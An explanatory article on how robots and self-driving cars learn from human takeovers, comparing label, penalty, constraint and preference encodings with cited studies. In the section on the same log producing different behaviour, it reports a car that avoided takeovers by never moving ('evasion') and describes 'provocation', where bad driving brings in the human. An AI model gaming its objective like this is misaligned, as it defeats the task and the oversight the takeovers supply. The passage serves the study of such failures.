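# How to encode a human takeover in a robot's or car's learning objective

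## Human takeovers and the four ways to train on them

Many robots and self-driving cars learn while a person watches. The machine acts by itself until the person dislikes what it is doing. The person then takes the wheel or the controller, does the job for a while, and hands control back. A takeover (or intervention) is a stretch of one or more steps in which the person's actions replace the machine's. Its first step is called the onset.

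Training on human takeovers grew out of a weakness in plain imitation. A car that learns only from recordings of good driving isn't trained on the situations its own small mistakes lead to, so one mistake tends to lead to another. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, addressed this by letting the half-trained machine do some of the driving and asking an expert what they would have done at each moment. But people give poor answers when they aren't really driving. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued that a driver needs to feel the car respond, and that DAgger interferes with this by using a weighted coin toss at each step to choose between the human's command and the machine's. In their version, the person alone decides who drives. They tried it on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked vehicles. The driver took control by turning a steering wheel and gave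 it back by pressing a button.

Takeovers are now used for training well beyond driving. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence combined takeovers with demonstrations and unassisted practice to train a robot that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso.

An encoding is a rule that turns the record of a takeover into a term of the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. Engineers have four main options. They can treat the person's action as the right answer and train the machine to copy it (a label). They can deduct points because the machine needed help (a penalty). They can limit the machine's actions or its scores for possible actions (a constraint). Or they can record only that the person's action was better than the machine's (a preference).

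### One takeover, step by step

A car's software might issue a command ten times a second. At each step it receives a state, which is a description of the situation. For the car that Kelly and colleagues used, the state was seven numbers, including the speed, the distance to each edge of the lane and the distance to the next obstacle. The person sees much more than this. The policy is the learned mapping from a state to an action, or to a distribution over actions, and the agent is the software that runs it. Here an action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering (negative means left) and one for acceleration (negative means braking).

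At step 40 the agent errs and the car starts drifting right, towards a parked van. The person takes over at step 48 (0.8 seconds after the mistake, since noticing and reacting take time). They drive for twelve steps, or 1.2 seconds, and the agent gets control back at step 60. At the onset of the takeover the agent proposes (0.2, 0.5), which means a bit further right and faster. The person applies (−0.5, −0.5), which steers left and brakes.

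Only one of these commands reaches the wheels. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, write the rule with a switch I, which is 1 if the person intervenes and 0 if not:

executed action = I × (human's action) + (1 − I) × (agent's action)

At step 47 the switch is 0 and the car executes the agent's command. At step 48 the switch is 1, and the car executes the human's braking action instead of the agent's command, (0.2, 0.5). Li and colleagues store the agent's command anyway, next to the human's action. No log can contain the result of that command, because the state at step 49 followed from the human's braking.

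The log therefore describes a team. The mixture of agent and human that controlled the car is the behaviour policy, and Li and colleagues give its probability for any action as a sum of two parts:

- the chance that the agent proposes the action and the person lets it pass;
- the chance that the agent proposes something the person would reject, multiplied by the chance that the person then chooses this action.

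The car encounters every situation after step 60 because a person first put it back in its lane. *UniIntervene++* (2026) makes the same observation about robots, noting that interventions affect which situations the data come from as well as which corrections the log contains. An agent that later drives alone won't have a person to put it back in its lane.

The either/or rule is a simplification. In *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), a system for two-armed robots with dexterous hands, the operator can take over fully or add small corrections while the policy stays in control. In the shared mode, the robot executes a blend of the two inputs, so the executed action is neither the operator's nor the policy's. The rule also makes the switch depend only on the current state and the proposed action, whereas *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) lets it depend on the agent's recent behaviour.

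The switch also gives the intervention rate, which is the share of steps (or of episodes, meaning complete runs) in which the person was in control. If the example drive lasts 100 steps, the rate is 12%. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) computes the rate over the latest five episodes by dividing total human-controlled steps by total steps, so longer episodes count more.

### Rewards, Q-values and backups

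Understanding the penalty in particular requires a few ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. A reward is a number attached to a step, and higher is better. The system tries to maximize the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, written γ, sets how quickly their weight falls. With γ = 0.95, a reward one step away keeps 95% of its weight and a reward seven steps away keeps 70%. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, interprets the discount factor as a measure of how far ahead the system looks. At ten steps a second, a discount of 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead.

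A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the estimated discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s. Training improves the estimate with a backup, also called a temporal-difference update:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy would choose there or, in some algorithms, the action with the highest Q-value. Each step's estimate depends on the next step's estimate, so repeated backups spread the effect of a reward to earlier and earlier steps.

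The example shows how backups spread blame to earlier steps. Suppose the only reward in the log is −1 at step 47, the last step before the takeover. Suppose also that everything from step 48 on is worth zero and the policy keeps choosing the actions it chose the first time. The Q-value at step 47 becomes −1. With γ = 0.95, successive backups give step 46 a value of −0.95, step 45 a value of −0.90, and the mistake at step 40 a value of −0.70. With γ = 0.5, the mistake would get only about −0.008. The backups also lower the values of steps before the mistake, so step 30, where the car was driving well, gets −0.42. Only other drives in which the same behaviour led to no takeover can correct that.

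Ordinary reinforcement learning would also include a reward for the task itself, such as points for progress down the road. Li and colleagues omit this reward, as do Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, because a formula for good driving is hard to write and easy to get wrong. The person's interventions and demonstrations are then the only supervision, so nothing else can correct a poor encoding of them.

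### What each encoding writes down

The table shows how a representative method for each encoding would record the example.

| Encoding | Entry in the training data | Part of the event it leaves unused |
|---|---|---|
| Label | At step 48 the correct action is (−0.5, −0.5); the person's actions at steps 49–59 are also correct | The agent's proposal, and all steps before 48 |
| Penalty | Reward −1 at step 47, reward 0 at all other steps | The person's actions as advice on what to do |
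| Constraint | Early steps must score as good enough, the last steps before 48 as bad; at steps 48–59 the person's action must beat every alternative | How good or bad a step was, beyond its side of the line |
| Preference | At step 48, (−0.5, −0.5) is better than (0.2, 0.5) | Steps 40–47, and how much better the person's action was |

The label row follows Kelly and colleagues, who add only human-controlled steps to the training set. The method assumes that the person drives well. If the person brakes too hard, the car learns to do the same.

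In *RLIF* (2023), Luo, Dong and colleagues doubted that assumption and built the penalty version. They reasoned that spotting a mistake is easier than correcting it optimally, so the moment of the takeover deserves more trust than the driving that follows. They keep the human-controlled steps in the data as ordinary experience, without assuming they were right. Other work, including *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021), puts the penalty one step later, on the first human-controlled step. The penalty then falls on step 48, when the person was driving, instead of step 47, when the agent was.

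*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses the constraint approach and treats a person's decision not to intervene as feedback too. The policy picks the action with the lowest cost score, and the log is used to set bounds on those scores. Steps that the person let pass must score below a threshold, and steps shortly before the takeover must score above it. During the takeover, the person's action must have a lower cost than any other. The log does not show where "shortly before" begins, so the engineer has to choose what fraction of the agent's run to mark as bad. In the example, the agent drove 48 steps, from 0 to 47. Marking the last sixth as bad catches exactly steps 40 to 47. Marking the last twelfth catches only steps 44 to 47 and labels the mistake itself as good driving.

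A preference pair requires less skill from the person than a label does, but more than the penalty. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) store the state with both actions, marking the human's as better and the agent's as worse, and train the policy to make the better action more probable relative to the worse one. The person's action only has to be better than what the agent was about to do, not the best available.

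Few systems use only one encoding, so the four names describe terms in an objective more reliably than they describe whole systems. Cai and colleagues add a label term to their preference term. Spencer and colleagues apply imitation as a constraint during the takeover. Li and colleagues rank the human's action above the agent's and also add a penalty at the takeover's onset.

### Same log, different behaviour

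All four entries come from the same two seconds of driving, but they reward different behavior. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A label from that takeover teaches the car to brake hard at the last moment, when it would be better to learn to avoid such situations. In the running example, the label likewise teaches a recovery for cars already heading for the van, and it provides no correction at step 40, where the trouble began.

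The penalty does reach back to step 40, but it doesn't specify how the car should avoid the takeover. The car can avoid it by keeping to the lane or by never setting off. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the car stayed at its starting point throughout the test. This is evasion, which means reducing takeovers by some means other than doing the task better. The reverse, provocation, can appear when human-controlled steps raise the agent's estimated value and nothing offsets the gain. Driving badly then raises that value by bringing the person in.

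The constraint scores all drives that a person would tolerate equally, including dull and slow ones. The preference pair shifts the policy away from (0.2, 0.5) in states like the one at step 48, but it doesn't change how the car approaches the van unless the engineer copies the pair to other states.

The intervention rate during training, meaning the share of steps a person controls, doesn't measure how well the car drives alone. Peng and colleagues compared several methods in a driving simulator, with a person at a keyboard. The person controlled 48% of the training steps under the method of Li and colleagues, and 79% under Intervention Weighted Regression, a label method that gives extra weight to human-controlled steps. Yet when the trained cars drove alone, the first reached its destination in 14% of episodes and the second in 47%. These look like single runs, so the exact gap isn't very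 reliable. Li and colleagues had reported 83% success for their method in the same simulator, with a steering wheel and with the person in control for 28% of the steps. A lower intervention rate didn't always go with worse driving, either. The new method that Peng and colleagues proposed had both the lowest intervention rate, 37%, and the highest success rate, 86%.

California's regulator has reached a similar view about real roads. Companies testing self-driving cars in the state drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). They had to report "disengagements", when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern. The DMV has since dropped this requirement. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports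 "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. The replacement rule requires companies to report takeovers in response to malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably.

A regulator only reads the takeover rate, whereas training adjusts the system thousands of times an hour to lower it in any way the encoding allows. Li and colleagues, like Peng and colleagues, therefore test their cars on roads not used in training, with no person ready to step in.

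## Reading a takeover: what its timing and its actions say

Before choosing an encoding, an engineer has to decide what a takeover is evidence of. The log of the running example contains three separate signals from the person:

- They stepped in at step 48, not earlier or later.
- They steered left and braked from step 48 to step 59.
- They did nothing from step 0 to step 47, and nothing again from step 60.

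Each of these can mislead. The person may have reacted late, taken over for a reason unrelated to the car's driving, or braked too hard. If they left the car alone, they may have approved of its driving or not been paying attention.

### When people step in

The simplest theory is that people take over in response to a bad action. Researchers often build simulated supervisors with a rule that triggers a takeover when the agent's current action is much worse than an expert's. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the theory on real people. Eight participants each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three manipulation tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps.

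To judge how well the robot was doing at each moment, they trained an expert policy and two value functions for each task. Q\* is the expert's Q-value for an action, and V\* estimates how good the state is if the expert continues from there. The robot earned a reward only for finishing the task, so both values mainly depend on how many steps remain, and a rising V\* means the robot is getting closer to finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 50 steps from success has a value of about 0.61, and one 100 steps away has a value of about 0.37.

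People tended to step in after a stretch in which V\* had leveled off or fallen, meaning that progress had stalled. The change in V\* over the preceding steps separated moments with and without an intervention much better than the ratio between the Q-values of the robot's action and the expert's. That ratio was nearly the same whether or not someone intervened, which suggests that people weren't reacting to single bad actions.

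The researchers explained an intervention protocol to the participants beforehand, and they describe people stepping in when the robot was failing or making "insufficient progress". If the instructions used similar words, they may have produced part of the pattern. Stalled progress is also a weak predictor of any particular takeover. A rule based on progress over the last nine steps caught 61% of interventions in held-out data, but only 17.5% of its alarms were correct. (A rule that looked for bad actions did worse, at 45% and 11%.) The best-fitting version of the progress rule reacted when value dropped by more than 0.158, which is a setback rather than a pause.

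Supervisors of a different kind of robot also watched for stalls. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and let them step in once per recording. Novices often mentioned that the robot had stopped moving. They also stepped in earlier than experienced users, who gave the robot more time to recover. Only five participants were experienced, but the result suggests that the timing of a takeover depends on the supervisor as well as on the robot's behavior.

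In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) trained a model to predict when people would correct a real robot arm, using 7,435 episodes in which 120 people watched the arm carry shapes to colored holes. They then removed one input at a time. The model's predictions got worse without a measure of how directly the arm was heading for the right hole or how efficient its path was. Its predictions got better without the distance to the goal for all but the latest corrections, which seems to count against a theory based on progress. But this robot followed smooth, planned paths, sometimes to the wrong hole, so a supervisor would rarely have seen it stall.

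Wang and colleagues conclude that people take the robot's recent history into account, which agrees with the value-function study. Their experiment is better evidence about which features of the motion matter, because both models they compared had access to the history.

They also found that timing, combined with where a person gripped the arm and the direction of the first push, improved the estimate of where that person wanted the shape to go, except when the data included the very latest corrections. Once the person had let go, the arm's position already showed where they wanted the shape, and timing didn't help.

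For the car, these findings suggest that the person who took over at step 48 was responding to the drift since step 40, not to the single command at step 47. An encoding that attributes the takeover only to the last command would miss most of the drift.

### What people do once they have control

Teegavarapu and colleagues used the same value functions to score the corrections. Because the values depend on the number of steps remaining, a logarithm converts them back into steps. The score for an action is then:

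suboptimality = steps to finish after this action ÷ steps to finish after the expert's action

A perfect action scores 1. People's full demonstrations of the tasks averaged 1.91, and their actions during takeovers averaged 3.16. A few wasted steps near the goal can raise the average a lot, because wasting a single step when the goal is one step away gives a score of 2. The 3.16 average therefore doesn't mean that takeovers took three times as long as they should have.

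A second measure covers whole takeovers and is easier to interpret. It compares the robot's progress toward finishing during a takeover with the progress the expert would have made in the same time. Progress was slower than the expert's in 83% of takeovers, and 30% left the robot further from finishing than when the person stepped in.

Even a poor correction can improve on the robot's action. The person's action had a higher Q-value than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. So people helped more often than not, but an engineer who assumed that the human's action was always better would have been wrong at least 30% of the time.

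Corrections also often followed a different strategy from the one the robot finally learned. In the states where people had intervened, the finished policy favored other actions, which had higher values under Q\*. The researchers think the person and the policy had often settled on different solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or from the right. Either can work, but a robot that learns to copy both may learn a poor mixture. The supervisor can't easily prevent this, because they see what the robot does but not the strategy it is converging on.

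These numbers may not generalize far. The study had eight participants, all familiar with remote control of robots, who worked in simulation with a 3D mouse and two camera views. People who can hold the robot's arm directly might correct it better. The measure of correction quality is also a learned estimate, and it may undervalue good strategies that the expert policy never used, in which case some corrections that look poor are only different in strategy.

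Still, the tunnel study suggests the same thing. Jiang and colleagues continued the simulation after each intervention to see what effect the help had. Robots that novices had helped didn't explore significantly more than robots left alone, and in one of the four scenarios the robot did better without human help.

In a car, even a good correction can look bad at first. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 real takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead. They calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. In 78.5% of cases, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched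 off, because braking takes time to work. The whole takeover in the running example lasts 1.2 seconds, so an engineer who judged it by whether things improved during that time could rate a competent driver poorly.

### When nobody steps in

In the running example, the person leaves the car alone for 88 of the 100 steps. A basic label method discards these steps. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that this wastes information, since a person who could have intervened and didn't was probably satisfied. To use that information, they built a mathematical model of the decision to intervene.

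In their model, the person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do. They have to guess the robot's next action, because they can't see it in advance. They also take into account that intervening is an effort. The chance that they step in is:

chance of takeover = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

Here c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Statisticians call this a probit model. When the benefit of intervening equals the effort, the chance of intervention is 50%. To get the overall chance in a given state, the model averages over the actions the person might take.

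The robot doesn't know these values, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the probability of a person choosing an action grows exponentially with its value. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between their log-probabilities under the person's policy, so log-probabilities can replace the values in the formula. Korkmaz and Bıyık use the policy being trained in place of the person's policy, and a second neural network to represent the person's guess about the robot.

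Suppose c is 1. At step 20 the car is driving well, and the person's preferred action has a log-probability only 0.2 higher than what they expect from the car. The chance of a takeover is Φ(−0.8), or 21%. At step 48 the difference is 2.5, and the chance is Φ(1.5), or 93%.

Training compares this prediction with what happened at every step, including steps without a takeover. If nobody steps in, the loss is 2.7 when the model predicted a 93% chance of a takeover and 0.24 when it predicted 21%. To reduce the loss on these steps, the policy has to rate the robot's expected action as nearly as good as the person's own. Training therefore treats the absence of a takeover as evidence that the robot was good enough to leave alone, not that its action was the best one. A second loss term, with equal weight, trains the policy to copy what people did during takeovers.

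Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people, who supervised a real robot arm putting a block through a matching hole. The model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier data, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in. In simulation, MILE also learned more from a few takeovers than most competing methods. But the simulated supervisors followed MILE's model of when to intervene, which gave it an advantage.

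The model has two acknowledged limits. It uses only the current state, whereas people seem to judge progress over time. An engineer can partly fix this by including recent states in the input, as Korkmaz and Bıyık did in three of their simulated tasks. The model also assumes that people correctly predict what the robot will do.

People's standards for stepping in may also change with the robot's competence. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of trials if left alone. With the weak robot, people failed to correct 11.3% of the trials that were heading for failure, compared with 2.8% with the strong robot. Unnecessary corrections rose from 2.0% with the weak robot to 9.8% with the strong one.

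The researchers had expected people to trust the strong robot more and correct it less. They now suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and are more lenient with a weak one. If people also become stricter as a single robot improves, then their not intervening early in training is weaker evidence of approval than their not intervening later. A model with a fixed c would not capture this change.

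### Correcting for reaction time

Because people take time to react, the onset comes later than the mistake. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, had to deal with this delay at Chef Robotics, where a two-armed robot assembles sandwiches. They were training a monitor to warn an operator as soon as something went wrong, so they needed to label moments as good or bad. The station already recorded when an operator was in control, and they turned these records into labels as follows:

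- They start the "bad" label 1.5 seconds before the onset.
- They exclude the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the onset, because the record doesn't show whether the robot was still doing well.
- The monitor also estimates how far the task has progressed. When training that estimate, they halve the weight of everything from 1.5 seconds before the onset until the operator lets go, mainly because the operator is the one acting during a takeover.

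Adding these labels to hand-marked mistakes raised the monitor's average precision, a 0-to-1 measure of how well its alarms pick out bad moments, from 0.38 to 0.82. At the same rate of false alarms, the monitor flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator took over, up from 35%. The test data also used takeovers to define mistakes, so the precision score measures how well the monitor predicts operators rather than how well it detects failures in general. The exact shift doesn't seem to matter much for this robot, since versions with a two-second shift also beat every version trained without takeover labels.

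The same settings work badly for the car in the running example. At ten steps a second, 1.5 seconds is 15 steps, so the "bad" label would start at step 33 and cover seven steps of good driving as well as the mistake at step 40. The excluded period would cover everything before step 33, leaving no examples of good driving from before the takeover. Sa and colleagues chose their settings for a task that takes over a minute and a monitor that samples it twice a second.

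A shorter shift of 0.5 seconds suits the car better, with a further 0.8 seconds excluded:

| Steps | Treatment | What the car was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–34 | Good | Driving well |
| 35–42 | Excluded | Driving well, then starting to drift from step 40 |
| 43–47 | Bad | Drifting towards the van |

No label is wrong now, but training leaves out the first three steps of the mistake. A real log doesn't mark where the mistake began, so an engineer would need to review a sample of takeovers by hand to estimate the usual delay.

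Even the onset can be unclear in a car. Wang and Zhou found that in real takeovers involving braking or steering, 65.6% of drivers acted before the log recorded the assistance switching off. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, less than one step in the example, but it is still safer to define the onset by the first movement of the pedal or wheel.

### Safety, comfort or style

None of these corrections helps if the driver took over for a reason unrelated to how well the car was driving, which is common on real roads. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers using driver-assistance systems. About 60% were for turns, lane changes, or stops at traffic lights and signs. Attaching a penalty to all of them would teach the car that driving normally towards a junction is a mistake.

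The researchers also reviewed 749 takeovers that showed signs of danger, such as a very short time to collision. In 43% of these, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. They selected these cases because they were extreme, so the numbers don't show what share of all takeovers were made for safety. The data also can't show what would have happened if the driver had left the system on.

Many of the remaining takeovers may be about comfort or personal style. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, worked with a Porsche system that controls a car's speed but not its steering. In an earlier road study of the same system, drivers most often reported intervening because they wanted a different speed in situations unrelated to other traffic. They also tended to intervene at particular places,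 such as a few curves, rather than at every similar place.

Schwager and colleagues therefore built a version that adjusts its speed at each point on a route after the driver intervenes there. Because drivers tend to react late and then overcorrect, it extends each pedal intervention backwards by half its length, up to three seconds, and averages the driver's speed with its own. In the running example, half the takeover is six steps, so the correction would start around step 42, close to the real mistake at step 40.

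The researchers tested the system with 43 people in a driving simulator, on a route where the system could handle every situation, so they could treat every intervention as a preference. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. The share of driving time with an intervention active fell from 55% to 23%, partly because the researchers stopped counting speed settings that the system had already learned. Interventions with the pedals alone fell from 22% to 12% of the time. Everyone tried the ordinary system first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

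The study shows that takeovers can help a system learn a driver's preferences. It can't show how often people override a car for safety, since its route gave them little reason to. Because the system learned from every intervention, it learned from accidental ones too, and drivers found these hard to undo. It could also exceed the speed limit if the driver had done so before.

This suggests sorting takeovers by cause before training on them. An engineer could leave out takeovers for planned turns and stops, train the general policy on those prompted by hazards, and use those that reflect a driver's taste only for that driver's settings. Schwager and colleagues recommend classifying interventions automatically and learning only from those that a driver repeats over several drives. The sorting won't be perfect. When Wang and Zhou's team reclassified 325 of their video clips, they chose the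 same category only 79% of the time.

### What each encoding assumes

The four encodings rely on different assumptions about the person, so the same flaw in the data can ruin one and barely affect another.

| Encoding | What has to be true | Evidence on whether it is |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Good corrections: the person's action is worth copying | 83% of takeovers made slower progress than an expert would have (Teegavarapu and colleagues) |
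| Penalty | Informative timing: a takeover means that the agent was recently doing badly | Robot supervisors often stepped in after stalls or setbacks, but about 60% of road takeovers were turns, lane changes or stops (Wang and Zhou) |
| Constraint | A meaningful boundary: what the person let pass was acceptable, and what came just before the takeover was not | People failed to correct 11.3% of a weak robot's failures and 2.8% of a strong robot's (Wang and colleagues) |
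| Preference | A valid comparison: the person's action was better than the agent's in the same state | True for 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant (Teegavarapu and colleagues) |

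## Using the human's action as a training label

The simplest way to train on a takeover is to have the car learn to copy the person's actions, which researchers call behavioral cloning. If the person drove from step 48 to step 59, the log holds twelve states, each paired with the action the person took, and the car learns to take those actions in those states. The method works the same way on corrections as on full demonstrations of a task.

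Training minimizes a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the policy matches the data. For one labeled step, a common choice is:

loss = −log π(human's action | state)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s. The lower the probability the policy gave to the person's action, the larger the loss.

Suppose the policy's output is a bell curve centered on its preferred action, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both steering and acceleration. At step 48, the center is (0.2, 0.5), the person's action is (−0.5, −0.5), and the loss is 3.4. If training moves the center to the person's action, the loss falls to 0.45. When the width of the curve is fixed, the loss varies only with the squared distance between the two actions, which is why many papers write it as a squared error.

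### Why good demonstrations aren't enough

Recordings of good driving also supply labels, but they leave out the situations the learner's own mistakes lead to. In the paper that introduced DAgger, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-optimal planning algorithm. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy often ended up right against one, had no example of what to do there, and stayed stuck. More recordings didn't help, because the planner never got stuck.

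The same paper bounds how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. The copy's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, the copy has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and a mistake can ruin up to T steps. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10 bad steps for a 100-step drive and 40 for a 200-step drive.

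DAgger reduces this extra cost, which researchers call regret, by collecting labels where the learner goes:

1. The expert does the task, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy does the task, sometimes sharing control with the expert, while the computer records every state it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. The engineer trains a new policy on all the data so far and returns to step 2.

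The bound becomes uTε plus a constant, so it grows in proportion to the task length T instead of its square. ε is the error rate in the states that the learners visit during training, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over right after it. If a good driver can recover from any single mistake with at most 5 bad steps, the main term for the 100-step drive is 0.5, and doubling the length of the drive doubles it. If the expert can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound can again grow with the square of T.

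The expert's skill also matters because the bound is relative to the expert's cost. Luo and colleagues instead measure regret against the best possible policy, with the expert's shortfall as a separate term. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that DAgger's bounds assume a policy that can achieve low error in the visited states and don't guarantee good performance from limited data.

The difference can be large in practice. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, with a person as the expert and one lap of new data per round. With plain cloning, the kart kept falling off the track at about the same rate however much data the program was trained on. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off.

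*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that plain cloning with the minus-log-probability loss can avoid the penalty for long tasks, at least when the expert always acts the same way in the same state. But *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that this kind of analysis is a bad fit for continuous actions such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors in such actions can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system. Preliminary evidence suggests that more complex policies avoid this growth. Expert data that covers a wide range of states also avoids it, and takeovers are one way to get such data.

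### Labels from the driver's seat

The labeling in DAgger's third step is difficult for people. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second robot task with 20 commands a second needs 600 labels, and for each one the person has to guess what they would have done. In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version, a person labels states only by taking control and driving through them.

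To test on a real car, Kelly and colleagues trained a first policy on 10,000 labels from ordinary demonstrations. They then refined it in five rounds, most of which added 2,000 labels. On five test layouts of obstacles, the car collided once and left the road six times with plain cloning. With DAgger it did each once, and with HG-DAgger it did neither. The researchers warn that this is too little driving for firm conclusions. In simulation, where they could test more, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. They suspect that the person's labels got worse as the software took control more often and the steering seemed to lag.

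The last round of HG-DAgger produced fewer than 2,000 labels because the driver had to take over less often. As the policy improves, it gets fewer new corrections to learn from.

A drawback of HG-DAgger is that it has no label before step 48, whereas DAgger would have collected the right action for step 40, when the drift began. Luo and colleagues write that DAgger's regret bound still holds when people choose when to take over. That seems optimistic for a driver who reacts late, because the bound depends on the error rate in all the states the policy visits, and the log has no labels for the states where this policy went wrong.

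The robot can also decide when to ask for help. With ThriftyDAgger, a method that *Physical AI* covers, the robot asks when the situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates that the task is likely to fail. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of the takeover as a key factor in how useful the resulting labels are, and uses feedback from the expert to adjust that timing.

Kelly and colleagues used the moment of takeover to set a safety threshold, not to train the policy. They trained several networks and measured how much the networks' outputs disagreed, which they called doubt. The threshold was the average doubt at the later takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy had about 12 times as many collisions per meter when it started in states above the threshold as when it started in states below it.

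### Giving rare corrections more weight

HG-DAgger discards the steps where the agent was in control. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that a policy trained without those steps can change a lot between rounds and start making new mistakes. Copying the agent's own actions keeps the new policy close to the old one.

But if the engineer simply puts all 100 steps of the running example into one dataset, 88 train the policy to repeat what it already does and only 12 train it to make the correction. In a longer log from a better policy, the human's actions might make up only 1% of the steps. The policy can then reach a low average loss while learning almost nothing from the corrections.

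Mandlekar and colleagues propose Intervention Weighted Regression, which keeps human and agent steps in separate datasets and samples equally from both. In the example, with 88 agent steps for every 12 human steps, each human step then counts about 7.3 times as much as an agent step. Mandlekar and colleagues reason that people tend to take over at bottlenecks, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, where only a precise sequence of actions works. The corrections show where the bottlenecks are and how to get through them.

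They tested the method on a simulated arm that people steered by moving a smartphone. In a task of putting a rod through a ring, the final policy succeeded 87.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% without the balancing and 75.3% with HG-DAgger. In a coffee-making task with three operators, the new method succeeded 87.5% of the time and HG-DAgger 69.6%. These are averages of the best checkpoint from each training run, so they somewhat overstate every method's performance.

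When the researchers trained their method on the data that HG-DAgger had collected for the ring task, it still reached 87.3%, so better corrections don't explain the gap.

Equal sampling has an obvious flaw, which is that the agent's half of the data includes the drift toward the van. The policy learns to copy steps 40 to 47 as if they were good driving. Sirius, a system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built for robot arms, deals with this by sorting steps into four classes:

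- Full demonstrations keep their natural share of the data.
- Human corrections get half of the total weight.
- The 15 steps before each takeover get no weight, because the operator took about two seconds to react.
- The agent's other steps get whatever is left.

A step's weight is its class's target share divided by that class's actual share. The table shows how each method would divide the training weight if the running example were the only data. The entries for Sirius apply when the engineer has shortened the excluded period to exactly the eight steps of drifting.

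| Steps | All steps equal | HG-DAgger | Intervention Weighted Regression | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 steps of good driving by the agent | 80% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| 8 steps of drifting (40–47) | 8% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 12 steps of human driving (48–59) | 12% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Liu and colleagues compared the two weighting schemes on two simulated and two real tasks, and Sirius did better on all four after three rounds. In the simulated tasks, they also varied the share of the weight given to corrections, and success was highest when that share was 50%. They think this is because a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections, while a larger one leaves too little variety in the data. Giving the pre-takeover steps the same weight as the agent's other steps also made the policy worse. Each method had only one training run on the real robots. Each task also had only one operator,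 so the best settings could differ for other people.

Another of their experiments suggests that much of the useful information is in the corrections. They limited the stored data to 500 runs, discarding those with the fewest interventions first. In one task this kept about 15% of the data, and the resulting policy was at least as good as one trained on everything.

### Corrections in vision-language-action policies

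A vision-language-action policy is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Amin and colleagues train one such policy, π∗0.6, to fold laundry and make coffee, using corrections both as labels and as data marked with an advantage.

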